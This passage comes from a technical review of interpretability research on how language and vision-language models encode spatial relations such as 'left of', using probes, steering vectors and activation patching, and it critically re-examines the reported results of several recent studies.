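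It is unclear whether Tehenan and colleagues held out objects. Their appendix lists 61 nouns and describes a 90/10 split into disjoint training and test sets, which suggests that about six nouns were new to the probe. But the stated purpose of the split was to test unseen pairs, so perhaps only the pairs were new. For two other models they used 100,000 sentences with four relations. The listed nouns yield at most 61 × 60 × 4 = 14,640 different sentences, so unless they added nouns, most of the 100,000 were repeats, and a random split would put copies of the same sentences in both sets.

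The missing detail matters less for a written description than it would for a picture, because a trace of the relation word carries over to new objects anyway.

They also looked for the objects themselves in the plane and found that activations for the first object clustered by relation, with 77.5% in the right cluster. But in "the cup is above the table", the model computes the activation at "cup" before reading "above", so that activation can't contain the relation word. The clusters must come from a later token, such as a second mention of the cup, and may again reflect the relation word.

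For the steering experiment, they added a relation's vector to the last token's activation just before the model named the direction in which the object lay. Each relation had 100 trials:

| Relation steered towards | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| above | 100 |
| below | 100 |
| left | 100 |
| right | 79 |
| in front | 62 |
| behind | 5 |

The total is 446 out of 600, or 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

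Their scoring can't distinguish a vector that changes where the model represents the cup from one that only makes the word "left" more likely, but reversing the roles in the question would. Suppose we steer towards "left" and ask where the table is relative to the cup. If steering has moved the cup to the left in the model's representation, the correct answer is "right". If it has only made the word more likely, the model will still output "left".

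The tests support a narrower claim, that the last token of a sentence carries a linear trace of its relation and that this trace is much the same for many nouns. In one model, the traces of "left" and "right" also lie along a common axis. Adding some of these vectors changes which relation the model names. None of the tests shows that the vectors encode anything about a particular cup and a particular table.

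### When the answer is not a relation word

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, set problems that avoid this difficulty, because the model answers with a single letter from four options. They used three families of task:

- **Relational reasoning.** The model reads facts in scrambled order, such as "D is behind C", "B is left of A", "C is behind B" and "E is right of D", and has to say where E is relative to A. (The steps left and right cancel, so E is directly behind A.)
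- **Orientation.** The model starts facing north, reads a list of turns and gives its final heading.
- **Program execution.** The model starts at (0, 0, 0), reads a list of moves, reflections and rotations, and gives the final position.

Each family had 2,000 training problems and 200 test problems in each of English, Chinese and Arabic. The probes predicted the relative position, the heading or the final coordinates. Their score is R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. These are the English results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

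| Task | Accuracy (guessing: 25%) | Best R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 49% | 0.37 | 19 |
| Orientation | 28% | −0.01 | none useful |
| Program execution | 62% | 0.40 | 20 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the value for program execution is about 0.25, at layer 16.) An R² of 0.37 is far below the near-perfect scores of probes on single sentences. We would expect this gap if those probes mostly detect a particular word, because here the probe has to recover a position that no single word gives. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had similar probe scores for relational reasoning and program execution, yet answered only 4% and 2% of those problems correctly. Scores so far below chance suggest trouble with the answer format, so they are weak evidence about the model's spatial ability.

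An and colleagues conclude that spatial codes affect behaviour but are transient and fragmented. The evidence differs for each of these three claims.

The causal evidence comes mainly from program execution. The researchers changed one operation, for example from "move left" to "move right", and patched activations from the changed run into the original. The answer shifted towards the changed run's answer, most strongly for patches at layers 14–18. They also trained sparse autoencoders and deleted the features most relevant to the task. Accuracy fell by 14.5% in program execution and by 29% in orientation. The orientation figure is hard to interpret because accuracy there was 28% at best, so it can't have fallen by 29 points. A relative fall of 29% would leave it below chance on a variable that the probes couldn't find. For relational reasoning, the only family of problems about relations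 between objects, they describe how to construct the changed problems but report no patching results.

"Transient" refers to probe scores that peak in the middle layers and then drop. I don't think the drop is evidence against the codes, because the last layers have to turn a position into the letter "C", after which the position is no longer needed. In the base version of Qwen (before training to follow instructions), the best layer for both decodable tasks was the 31st, which is hard to reconcile with a middle-layer peak.

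Different tasks may well have separate codes, as "fragmented" implies, but the low overlap between their important features (12–18%) isn't good evidence for this. Each task had its own autoencoder, trained at its own layer, and two autoencoders can divide similar activations into different features. Each autoencoder also had to learn roughly 115,000 features from 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of text, or three or four tokens per feature.

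### An older idea: a relation as a map

A relation can also be linear without being a direction. Around 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton proposed representing each relation as a matrix that turns one thing's vector into another's. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in models of the time, using 47 relations that were mostly factual, such as which instrument a musician plays. If s is the activation at "Miles Davis" and o is the later activation from which the model predicts "trumpet", the two proposals are:

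relation as a direction: o ≈ s + b

relation as a linear map: o ≈ W·s + b

The matrix W and the vector b depend only on the relation, so they are the same for every musician. To see why the matrix is useful, suppose an activation has one number for a musician's instrument and another for their birthplace. If Davis's activation is (1, 5) and Cat Stevens's is (2, 3), keeping only the instrument should give (1, 0) and (2, 0). Multiplying by the matrix [1 0; 0 0] does this for both. Adding the same b to both can't, because b would have to be (0, −5) for Davis and (0, −3) for Stevens.

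Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map W from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s affect o. They then applied the map to other subjects and checked whether it gave the same next word as the full model. In GPT-J, a language model from 2021, the words matched more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. Adding a fixed vector instead gave fewer matches for every type of relation. Neither the map nor a fixed vector fitted some relations, such as the one from a company to its CEO, even though the model gave the correct answers.

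*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) later tested this more strictly by training maps on 80% of the subjects and testing them on the other 20%. It scored each answer as one divided by the correct word's rank in the whole vocabulary, so a map that always ranked the correct word first would score 1. Average scores at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) extended the analysis to every layer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) summarises recent findings as showing that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

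"Left of" differs from these relations because a cup has no permanent neighbour. A model can learn during training to associate Miles Davis with the trumpet, but a map from "cup" to "table" could work only if the model added information about the table to the cup's activation (or the reverse) while reading the description. A map between places needs only a fixed vector, because the next place to the right of x = 2 is x = 3 whatever object is there. Experiments are needed to tell whether spatial relations are more like facts about objects or more like steps between places.

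### Combining activations from two descriptions

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested both possibilities by intervention. They gave 11 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, short contexts that state two relations among three things, followed by a question. The 14 settings include family trees, comparisons of age and height, and three spatial relations: east–west, north–south and ahead–behind. A spatial context might be:

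"The library is east of the museum. The museum is east of the station."

The model must then answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the station is west of the library. Models with more than about ten billion parameters did this well in most settings, including when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Random strings provide a stronger held-out test than a probe can, because the model itself is unlikely to have learned any spatial facts about them.

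Qin and colleagues investigated how a model stores the relations. They recorded its activations at every token and layer of the context, replaced some with activations from another context, and asked questions about the combination, which they call a mosaic. The method builds on experiments with "binding IDs", vectors that mark which items in a text belong together.

Suppose the second context is "The school is east of the bank. The bank is east of the harbour." The researchers take the activations at the first "bank" and put them where the first "museum" was. There are two predictions:

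- If the model stores a relation as a tag on an object, the bank's activation contains a code for "west of the school". The tag moves with it, so the model should treat the bank as west of the school.
- If the activation contains only a name and a role in the description, the bank takes over the museum's role. The model should treat the bank as west of the library.

The second prediction was right. The tag would have been a conjunctive code, since it combines a relation with a particular reference, so the result counts against codes of that kind. The model also treated the bank as east of the station, although the second sentence still named the museum. The role is therefore "the middle one of the three" and isn't limited to one sentence. (The paper's main figures show family trees in Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models. The pattern held in every setting and model, provided that the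 model could solve the task to begin with.)

The role might have been just a position in the text, such as "fourth word". To check, Qin and colleagues swapped the position signals of the first two names. In another test, they inserted blank tokens so that each name's activation came from a run where it stood in the other's usual position. Neither change affected the answers much.

### Adding and subtracting a role

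If an activation is simply a name plus a role, then changing the role should shift it by the same vector for every name:

a(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role)

Qin and colleagues computed this shift from one name that appeared first in one context and last in another:

δ = a(school, last) − a(school, first) ≈ r(last) − r(first)

The component specific to the school cancels out. They then added δ to the first name in a new context and subtracted it from the last. If the formula holds, the model should answer as if the library and the station had exchanged roles, and in most settings it did. Because the direction was computed from one object and tested by intervening on others, this result comes much closer to demonstrating reuse than a probe or a promoted word does.

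There were exceptions, all among ordering relations, the group that includes the spatial ones. Judging by the order of settings in the supplement, the three examples that Qin and colleagues cite are east–west, north–south and ahead–behind. They suspect that the tokens just after a name hold copies of its role, and that these copies, which the intervention left unchanged, conflicted with the new role. This explanation is plausible but untested. For now, additive roles are better established for family relations than for spatial ones.

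δ moves a name from one end of a chain to the other, so it isn't a direction for "east of" either. The experiments show that the relational part of a description is preserved when the names change, so it can apply to new pairs. But nobody extracted a vector for "east of" and added it to a different description.

### A graph or a set of locations

The roles could still be locations. As it reads, the model might place the library at 0, the museum one step to the west and the station one step further, then compare places when a question comes. Or it might store the two stated relations as links in a graph and follow them only when asked. Qin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with two contexts that differ only in the first relation:

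- "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Carol is Alice's granddaughter.
- "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Carol is Alice's sister.

The researchers kept the activations from the first context but replaced those from the second "has daughter" through "Carol" with activations from the second context. If the model stores the family as a graph, those tokens contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both contexts, so Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter. If the model assigns each person a location, the replaced activations contain Carol's location in the other family, so she should become Alice's sister.

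The answers mostly fitted the graph across settings and models. The clearest exceptions came from family trees. When Qin and colleagues swapped the two contexts, so that Carol's activations came from the family in which she is a granddaughter, Gemma-3-27B's answers fitted a location on two questions and the graph on another. The model also became unreliable on whether Beth is Carol's mother, although this is true in both contexts.

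A location code would explain that last failure. Suppose the code counts generations upwards from Alice, who is at 0. In the context that supplied Beth, Beth is Alice's mother, at +1. In the context that supplied Carol, Carol is Alice's granddaughter, at −2. Combining the two puts Beth three generations above Carol, so Beth no longer looks like Carol's mother. A graph would not obviously explain the error. The model may contain both kinds of information, and Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which one it uses.

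The same experiment is harder to interpret for spatial relations. Reversing the first relation gives "The library is west of the museum. The museum is east of the station", which leaves open whether the library or the station is further west. A model that relied on the station's location should answer "unknown", while a model that followed links should still put the station west of the library. The answers generally matched what following links would predict. Qin and colleagues did see some shifts toward "unknown", but these models don't reliably give that answer even when their activations are unaltered.

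So the best sign of locations came from families, while the spatial settings, where coordinates seem most natural, gave no clear sign of them. I wouldn't conclude that models never build coordinates from text. Following the links takes little computation when there are only three places and two links, and coordinates might be more useful in a long description. Song and colleagues look for location and role codes using descriptions of three objects in a row, which are closer to a picture in this respect.

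### Looking up a role from a name, and a name from a role

In attention, a token's key determines how strongly later tokens draw on it, and its value is what they receive. If the model stores a graph of roles, it has to answer "Who is Beth's mother?" by finding Beth's role from her name, following a link to the mother's role, and finding the name for that role. The first step needs names in the keys, and the last needs names in the values.

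Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging keys or values over many contexts with different names, which removes the names and keeps the rest. The model still answered well when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but it failed with the opposite arrangement. About 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to support the answers in family trees.

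They then replaced a few of the values at "Alice" with the values for "Daisy" from another context. The model still answered "Beth" when asked for Alice's daughter, but it answered "Daisy" when asked for Beth's mother. Steering along a single relation direction should change both answers, not just one.

Qin and colleagues compare the whole arrangement to a classical symbol system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, with abstract roles, links between them and names attached, but say the description is only approximate. The edited model shows one difference, because it kept one answer and lost the other. That could not happen in a system that stored "Alice is Beth's mother" as a single proposition and used it to answer both questions.

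## In vision-language models, is the reusable code a relation or an object's location?

In a vision-language model, the vision encoder produces an activation for each image patch, a small projection network converts these activations into image tokens, and the language backbone processes the image tokens followed by the question. The model might compute "left of" along the way and store it, or it might pass on the two objects' locations and compare them only when it answers. So far, researchers have mostly isolated codes for locations, which carry over to new objects quite well, and there is less evidence for a stored relation.

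### From image tokens to object names

Kang and colleagues first looked for the tokens that contain the location information. They ran a model on a COCO-Spatial photograph with a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", and again on the mirror image with the same question. At one layer they replaced some activations in the first run with those from the second, and measured the effect as:

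shift = [P(original) − P(patched)] / [P(original) − P(mirrored)]

Each P is the probability of the correct answer for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model answers as if it had received the mirror image.

Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers and a weaker one in later layers. Replacing all the text tokens had an effect that grew in later layers. Replacing only the names of the two objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that the location information moves from the image tokens to the object names, and from there to the rest of the question.

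As a control, they recoloured the photograph instead of mirroring it, and the shifts ranged erratically from about −20 to 20. They take this as a sign that the mirror test isolates spatial information, but much of the noise comes from the formula, whose denominator is close to zero because recolouring barely changes the probability of "left". If the probability is 0.90 for the original and 0.89 for the recoloured image, a patch that lowers it to 0.80 gives a shift of 10.

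Colour words may also encode locations. In another test, two objects kept their places and exchanged colours. Replacing the activation at the word "backpack" had no effect, but replacing the activations at the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer. This pattern held on average over 100 images. Kang and colleagues suggest that each colour word carries the location of that colour, which the model matches with the backpack's location. The same result would also occur if the colour word stored the name of the object with that colour.

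### Extracting the spatial IDs

To isolate the location code, Kang and colleagues placed 55 computer-rendered objects on random backgrounds in 90 different pairs. One object could be in any of 16 cells and the other in any of the remaining 15, at four sizes, which makes 90 × 4 × 16 × 15 = 86,400 images. The spatial ID of a cell, Δ, is what remains of the activation at the object's name after subtracting that object's own average, averaged over all objects. The horizontal direction is the average difference between two IDs in the same row. There are 4 rows and 6 pairs of columns:

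d = (1/24) × sum over rows and pairs of columns of [Δ(right-hand cell) − Δ(left-hand cell)]

In the toy example from the beginning, the four columns had the IDs −1.5v, −0.5v, 0.5v and 1.5v. The six differences between them add up to 10v, so their average is d = 1.67v, which points along v as expected.

In the middle layers of the models, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid when projected onto the horizontal and vertical directions. IDs computed from 6, 20 or 56 pairs of objects are nearly identical. The grid also appears when the question is only "Is there an x or y in the image?", so the models attach locations to names even when the question isn't about space. In robustness checks on the extraction, the two directions accounted for roughly half or more of the variance in the IDs, so they don't fully describe an ID. In some of the 11 models, the two directions were also highly correlated,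 which would make left/right hard to separate from above/below.

### How attention could write a position into a word

A simple argument explains why such a code would be the same for every object. Kang and colleagues write the image token for patch p as a sum:

x(p) = s + P·ψ(p) + a small error

Here s is the content of the patch, ψ(p) is a list of numbers that encodes its position, and the matrix P converts those numbers into part of an activation. Suppose that an attention head at the word "cup" attends only to the patch with the cup, p\*. It adds W·x(p\*) to the word's activation, where W is the product of the head's own matrices. Subtracting the average over all cells removes the word's original activation and the content s, and leaves:

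Δ(p\*) ≈ W·P·[ψ(p\*) − average of ψ]

Nothing on the right depends on the object, so the same head would copy the same position signal for a lamp, as long as it can find the lamp. The model therefore needs nothing extra to transfer across objects, and this transfer doesn't show whether it can compare any two of them.

The argument assumes that attention concentrates on one patch and that the cup's patch has the same content wherever the cup is. As a check, the researchers fitted linear maps from position encodings to spatial IDs in three models. Maps restricted to three independent directions explained 85–90% of the variation, and maps restricted to two explained 46–61%. The researchers measured the fit on the same data they used to find the maps. They think the three directions are horizontal, vertical and radial.

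### Steering with an oversized vector

If the model uses spatial IDs, adding one to an object's name should change where the model represents the object. In 100 COCO photographs, adding IDs from the right of the grid to the target's name made the model more likely to answer "right", and adding IDs from the left made it more likely to answer "left", regardless of which answer was correct. The ID vectors came from rendered objects on a grid but also worked on ordinary photographs, which is good evidence of a shared location code.

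Answers to questions about distance suggest that the model also compares the target's location with the reference's. Moving the target's code to the right made "far" more likely when the reference was on the left, but "near" more likely when the reference was on the right. If the model used only the target's location, the change would have had the same effect in both cases.

The largest test covered all of COCO-Spatial and 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Kang and colleagues added the IDs most likely to reverse the model's answer. The median model reversed about 64% of its answers, compared with 29.5% when they added noise vectors of the same length.

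They scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation it was added to, and subtracted the ID of the mirrored cell, scaled in the same way. The subtraction should usually make the added vector longer, not shorter as they write, because the IDs of mirrored cells point in opposite horizontal directions. In the toy example, subtracting the rightmost column's ID from the leftmost column's gives −1.5v − 1.5v = −3v. If the two scaled IDs are exact opposites, the added vector is ten times as long as the activation, and little of the word's original content can remain. So the experiment shows that this direction can control the answer, but not that differences of the size found in normal use do.

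The size of the vectors probably also explains why noise reversed so many answers. If a disruption made every answer random, half of them would be reversed, so a rate of 29.5% is what we would get if 59% of the answers became random. Disruption alone can't explain the 64% rate, which is above half. But the comparison somewhat favours the spatial IDs, because the researchers reported the three layers where the IDs had the greatest effect and measured the noise at those same layers.

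The effect also differs between models. In a separate comparison of four models, adding the vectors at the object names succeeded 81% and 72% of the time in two Qwen models, but only 46% and 48% in two LLaVA models. Adding the same vectors at the words "left" and "right" in the question succeeded 15–48% of the time, so the vectors work mainly, but not only, at the object names.

Kang and colleagues also examined mistakes by LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B. They read each object's horizontal position from its name and subtracted the reference object's position from the target's. When the models answered wrongly, this difference tended to deviate from the true one in the wrong direction. Adding the correct IDs at the first layer raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic scenes by about 13%. LLaMA, which made fewer mistakes on these scenes to begin with, improved by at most about 1%.

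Depth seems to have no code of its own in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the only model tested for this. Steering an object's height changed the model's answers about "in front" and "behind" as well as "above" and "below". The paper contradicts itself on the direction of this effect, reporting both that higher IDs favour "in front" and that "above" overlaps with "behind". The overlap is what we would expect from photographs, where distant things tend to appear higher up. Either way, one location code serves two relations, so moving along it can't by itself mean "above".

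### Locations spread over the background

Kelly Cui and colleagues, who patched the last token in the experiment with three coloured squares, also studied image tokens as they enter the language backbone. They trained linear probes on 90 images to tell whether a token belonged to the first, second or third object in a row or column, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate on 30 other images. For the squares, these 120 images cover every arrangement of six colours in three places (6 × 5 × 4 = 120), and the probes had seen every test colour in training.

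When the researchers applied the probes to the rest of the image, the predictions formed strips. Empty background above the left-hand square was classified as "left", much like the square itself. They suggest that background tokens encode the order of nearby objects. A simpler explanation may be that each patch encodes its own column number, which the probe decodes. The timing of the strips fits this explanation. Gemma-3-4b adds a position vector to each patch at the start, and its strips are present before any attention. Qwen2-VL-7B uses position only inside attention. Its probe was at chance on the starting activations, and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

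To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers moved location codes without moving colours. Suppose an image has a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. In a second image, red and blue are swapped. The researchers took the red square's tokens from the second image and used them to replace the red square's tokens in the first. They did the same for blue. Each square in the first image then kept its colour but had the location code of the opposite side, so a model that relies on the code should answer "blue" instead of "red".

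Patching the squares together with their background strips reliably changed the answer, both at the input to Qwen2-VL-7B's backbone and at layers up to 24, but patching only the squares did not. So although a probe can read a square's location from the square's own tokens, changing those tokens alone isn't enough to reliably change the answer.

However, the strips are much larger than the squares. The image has 12 × 12 tokens, each square covers 2 × 2, and each strip is 4 wide. If the strips run the full height, the successful patch replaced 96 of the 144 tokens, and the unsuccessful one replaced 8. The background contains no colours, so the result still shows that the model uses location information outside the objects. Patching the background without the squares would show whether that information is enough by itself.

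### Place in the picture or place in the order

"Left" in these probes could mean a column of the image or a rank among the objects. To separate the two, Kelly Cui and colleagues shifted the row of three squares so that one spot held the rightmost square in some images and the leftmost square in others. A probe that used only the column would be right half the time about the square in that spot and every time about the other two, for an overall accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. At the start of Gemma's vision encoder, a probe trained on both layouts scored 81%. Ten layers later it scored 99%, so by then a square's activation depends on where the other squares are.

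The activations also retain the column. Probes trained on one layout and tested on the other scored at most 10% in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Patching results were also mixed, with some answers following the column and others the rank.

A rank such as "leftmost of three" depends on the other objects, so it is more relational than a column number. But it doesn't involve a particular reference object, as "left of the green square" does. The last-token experiment, in which "third square" carried over from one image to another, doesn't show whether the model transferred a rank or a relation. The reference in every question was the middle square, so "third in the row" and "right of the reference" describe the same square, and the patched activation could have contained either. If the reference were the first square and the question asked for its immediate neighbour, a transferred relation would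 select the second square and a transferred rank would select the third.

### The language backbone's own code

The language backbone can also build a code for order. Kelly Cui and colleagues replaced every square with a square of the same colour that had stood alone in the middle of another image, and replaced the background with tokens from an empty image. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60% for squares, 62% for geometric shapes and 43% for everyday objects, where guessing gives 33%. Some of this loss may come from misleading rather than missing information, since all three replacement objects carried the code for "middle".

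The model still did better than chance, and now patching the squares alone changed the answer in layers 11–20. The backbone must have inferred the order from the tokens' positions in the sequence. In the shifted layouts, this code tracked rank and contained little information about the column. The researchers regard it as a backup because the vision encoder's location information dominates when available.

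Pixtral-12B was an exception. Patching strips had no effect at the input to its backbone and worked only in layers 8–17, the same layers in which patching the objects worked after the replacement. Pixtral's backbone therefore seems to construct the order itself. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, while the other four models answered at least 98%.

### Does strengthening the code correct mistakes?

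In photographs from COCO-Spatial, Kelly Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to all image tokens and counted how many previously wrong answers became right. A model had to answer correctly with the two options in either order, so guessing would score 25%. The headline figures, 40% of mistakes corrected in Gemma-3-4b and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, allow each item its own best strength between 1 and 15. A user who didn't know the right answers couldn't choose the strength in this way. These are the shares of mistakes corrected under stricter rules:

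| How they chose the strength | Gemma-3-4b, probe | Gemma-3-4b, random | Qwen2-VL-2B, probe | Qwen2-VL-2B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each item | 40.2% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| One strength for all items | 26.8% | 7.7% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| Chosen on other mistakes, left/right | 22.0% | 17.1% | 32.3% | 16.1% |
| Chosen on other mistakes, above/below | 28.6% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 19.0% |

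The last two rows are based on only 21 to 41 mistakes per model. For left/right in Gemma, the probe directions corrected 9 of the 41 mistakes, and the random directions corrected 7.

The table also leaves out answers that the change made wrong. When the researchers tested all 440 items at a strength of 6, Qwen2-VL-2B still improved, from 60% to 71%. Gemma rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the change made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong.

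It is also unclear why the method works. The paper's formula adds the same vector to every image token. If the model compares two locations, shifting both by the same amount does not change the comparison. Any benefit must come from a less direct effect, such as later layers responding more strongly to location in general.

In Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe trained on What'sUp photographs corrected 48% of the left/right mistakes on COCO-Spatial, about the same as a probe trained on COCO-Spatial itself (47%). Transfer in the other direction was weaker: the COCO-Spatial probe corrected 32% of the mistakes on What'sUp, compared with 43% for the What'sUp probe. The two collections differ in their objects and backgrounds, so the effect doesn't depend on the specific ones in the training images.

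But a probe trained on left and right corrected 33% of the mistakes about above and below, almost as many as the 35% for a probe trained on above and below. Random directions corrected 2%. The left/right probe read vertical positions with only 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Kelly Cui and colleagues propose that the two axes share a component for "first" and "second". This is plausible because the backbone receives image tokens row by row, so an object comes earlier if it is higher up, or further left in the same row.

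If they are right, the direction is reusable across objects and axes, but it doesn't stand for "left of", and the model would need something else to distinguish "left" from "above". If the added vector only makes the model more sensitive to location, it doesn't stand for "left of" either. Kang and colleagues found a cleaner separation between the axes in LLaVA. Horizontal steering didn't change the answers about "above" and "below", and vertical steering didn't change those about "left" and "right". They steered individual object names towards chosen places, which is a more specific change than shifting the whole image.

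### A relation inside the vision encoder?

*Reading Images Like Texts* makes the best theoretical case that the reusable code is something more relational than a location. Its argument concerns rotary position encoding, which the vision encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL use. The encoding rotates a patch's query and key (the vectors that determine how much patches attend to one another) by angles proportional to the patch's row and column. How much a patch of the cup attends to a patch of the table then depends on the offset between them.

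Suppose that the two objects are m columns apart in the same row, each patch's horizontal query and key have two numbers, and θ is the angle per column. Apart from a part that is the same in both cases, the weight that the cup's patch gives to the table is:

cup on the left: a·cos(mθ) − b·sin(mθ)

cup on the right: a·cos(mθ) + b·sin(mθ)

with a = q₀k₀ + q₁k₁ and b = q₀k₁ − q₁k₀, where q is the cup's query and k is the table's key. Attention multiplies this weight by the table's value vector and adds the result to the cup's activation. The cup's own activation therefore contains a component that changes when the relation to the table changes.

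This explains why "left" and "right" would be opposites for a given pair, but it doesn't yield one direction for all pairs. The component points along the reference object's value vector, which is the table's in one pair and the sofa's in another. Its sign can also differ. For example, q = (1, 0) for the cup and k = (0, 1) for the table give b = 1, but q = (0, 1) for a lamp and k = (1, 0) for the sofa give b = −1. A trained encoder could still produce a common direction if the vectors of all objects shared suitable parts.

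*Reading Images Like Texts* then examines difference vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on subset B of What'sUp, subtracting the reference object's average activation from the target's. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors for "left" and "right" lie on opposite sides along one line, and those for "in front" and "behind" lie roughly at right angles to it. The pattern breaks down without the position encoding. The 400 vectors come from choosing tokens at random 100 times for each relation, so we can't infer from their number how many pairs of objects share the pattern. Location codes alone would also produce this pattern, because the researchers, not the model, do the subtraction. In these tabletop photographs, an object behind another also appears higher in the image, so the second axis may be height rather than depth.

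One intervention seems to favour the view that a single object's tokens encode the relation. When the researchers replaced one object's tokens with the other's, the average probability of the right answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. They conclude that either object's tokens contain enough to determine the relation. But the background strips were still in place, and a model can use them to recover the layout, so they could also explain the result.

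They also blended in activations from scenes with the opposite relation. Blending "right" into "left" scenes clearly lowered performance, but blending in "behind" did not. We would expect this if "left" and "right" share an axis.

### Changing only the position code

All of these patches change activations, so they don't show what produced the location information. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Enhao Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column numbers that the vision encoder uses, without changing the pixels. With ten columns numbered 0 to 9, a cup in column 2 gets the number 7 and a table in column 6 gets the number 3.

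With the position codes of the image patches mirrored, the models usually gave the same answers as they did for a truly mirrored photograph. On 383 left/right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, the answers agreed 93% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 90% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 84% in InternVL3-2B. Without mirrored codes, the agreement was 9%, 6% and 20%. Enhao Cui and colleagues point out that the architecture makes this partly predictable. A vision encoder treats all patches in nearly the same way apart from their position codes, so mirroring the codes is almost the same as rearranging the patches.

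With only two possible answers, disruption could also produce many of the changes, so they tried other rearrangements. They located both objects in 57–63% of the questions that a model had answered correctly for the photograph and for its mirror image, and measured how many of these answers changed:

| Rearrangement of the column numbers | Answers that changed, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Keeps the order of the two objects | 19–50% |
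| Reverses their order without mirroring | 60–74% |
| Mirror | 84–96% |

The order of the objects clearly matters, but scrambling the code also disrupts the answers in itself. Shifting all columns by half the width changed 78–84% of the answers, but this shift is not a neutral control, because it reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the middle. With ten columns, for example, objects in columns 2 and 6 move to columns 7 and 1.

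The test still doesn't show whether the model compares two locations. Reversing the objects' order often also moves the target to the other half of the picture, and the researchers did not separate the two effects. A rule that gave "left" for any target left of the middle would pass many of the same tests.

They also found that the position code matters for depth. Mirroring the row numbers changed 44% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object was closer, while mirroring the column numbers changed 20%. Randomly rearranging the rows changed about half as many answers as mirroring them, mostly in the same direction, towards naming the higher object as closer. The model's tendency to treat higher objects as farther away therefore depends on an intact height code. This supports the link between height and depth in LLaVA, but mirroring doesn't specifically reverse the tendency.

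### Where the accounts disagree

Different studies locate the decisive signal in the object names, in the background of the image or in the encoder's position code. These are partly stages of one route, in which the encoder's position code gives each image token a location, attention copies the location to the words of the question, and the last token collects the information for the answer. Enhao Cui and colleagues also cite a study of Qwen3-VL-4B that swapped activations between a photograph and its mirror image, and found that the model reads spatial relations from the text tokens of the question. That also fits the route, although representing a relation at those tokens would take a step beyond copying a location there.

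The accounts conflict more directly over how late in the network the image tokens matter. In the mirror test by Kang and colleagues, the image tokens stopped having an effect after the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Kelly Cui and colleagues could change the answer by patching the image tokens as late as layer 24 of 28. The difference may come from the questions used. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the model can attach both locations to words and no longer needs the image. "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" names only the reference object and has no word that identifies the target, so the model still needs the image tokens to find the right square and its colour.

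A second disagreement is about whether the language backbone builds an important code of its own from the positions of the tokens. If it does, mirroring those positions should change the answers. Enhao Cui and colleagues mirrored the backbone's position numbers and, separately, the order in which it receives the tokens. Neither changed more than about 3% of the left/right answers. In Qwen2.5-VL the test of position numbers is weak, because mirroring them alters the backbone's rotations by at most 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, mirroring them alters the rotations by 0.32 radians on average, and the answers still hardly changed.

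These results are compatible with a backup that matters only when the encoder's information is missing. After the researchers removed the encoder's column code, accuracy on left/right questions fell to about 50%. Each model then answered fewer than 50 questions correctly for both the photograph and its mirror image. On these questions, mirroring the backbone's order and position numbers together changed about 30% of the answers. Nobody has run this test on Pixtral, the model whose backbone seems to supply most of the left/right signal, so the main source of that signal may well differ between designs.

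## How do trained models mark which object is located relative to which?

A model that has both objects' locations must also track which object the question is about. If a cup is to the left of a table, the answer is "left" when the question is about the cup and "right" when it is about the table. Research on how models do this began with the simpler problem of tracking which words in a text description belong together.

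### Binding IDs in text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts stating that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. They proposed that the model adds a shared label, a binding ID, to the activations of words that belong together:

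h(Alice) = Alice + b(person, 0) and h(France) = France + b(country, 0)

h(Bob) = Bob + b(person, 1) and h(Thailand) = Thailand + b(country, 1)

Each b is a vector that doesn't depend on the particular person or country. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activations of second-mentioned and first-mentioned countries over many texts. This gives b(country, 1) − b(country, 0). They added it to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the one at "Thailand", which should exchange the two countries' IDs. They did the same for the people, and then for both at once. These are the results for a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters:

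| IDs exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
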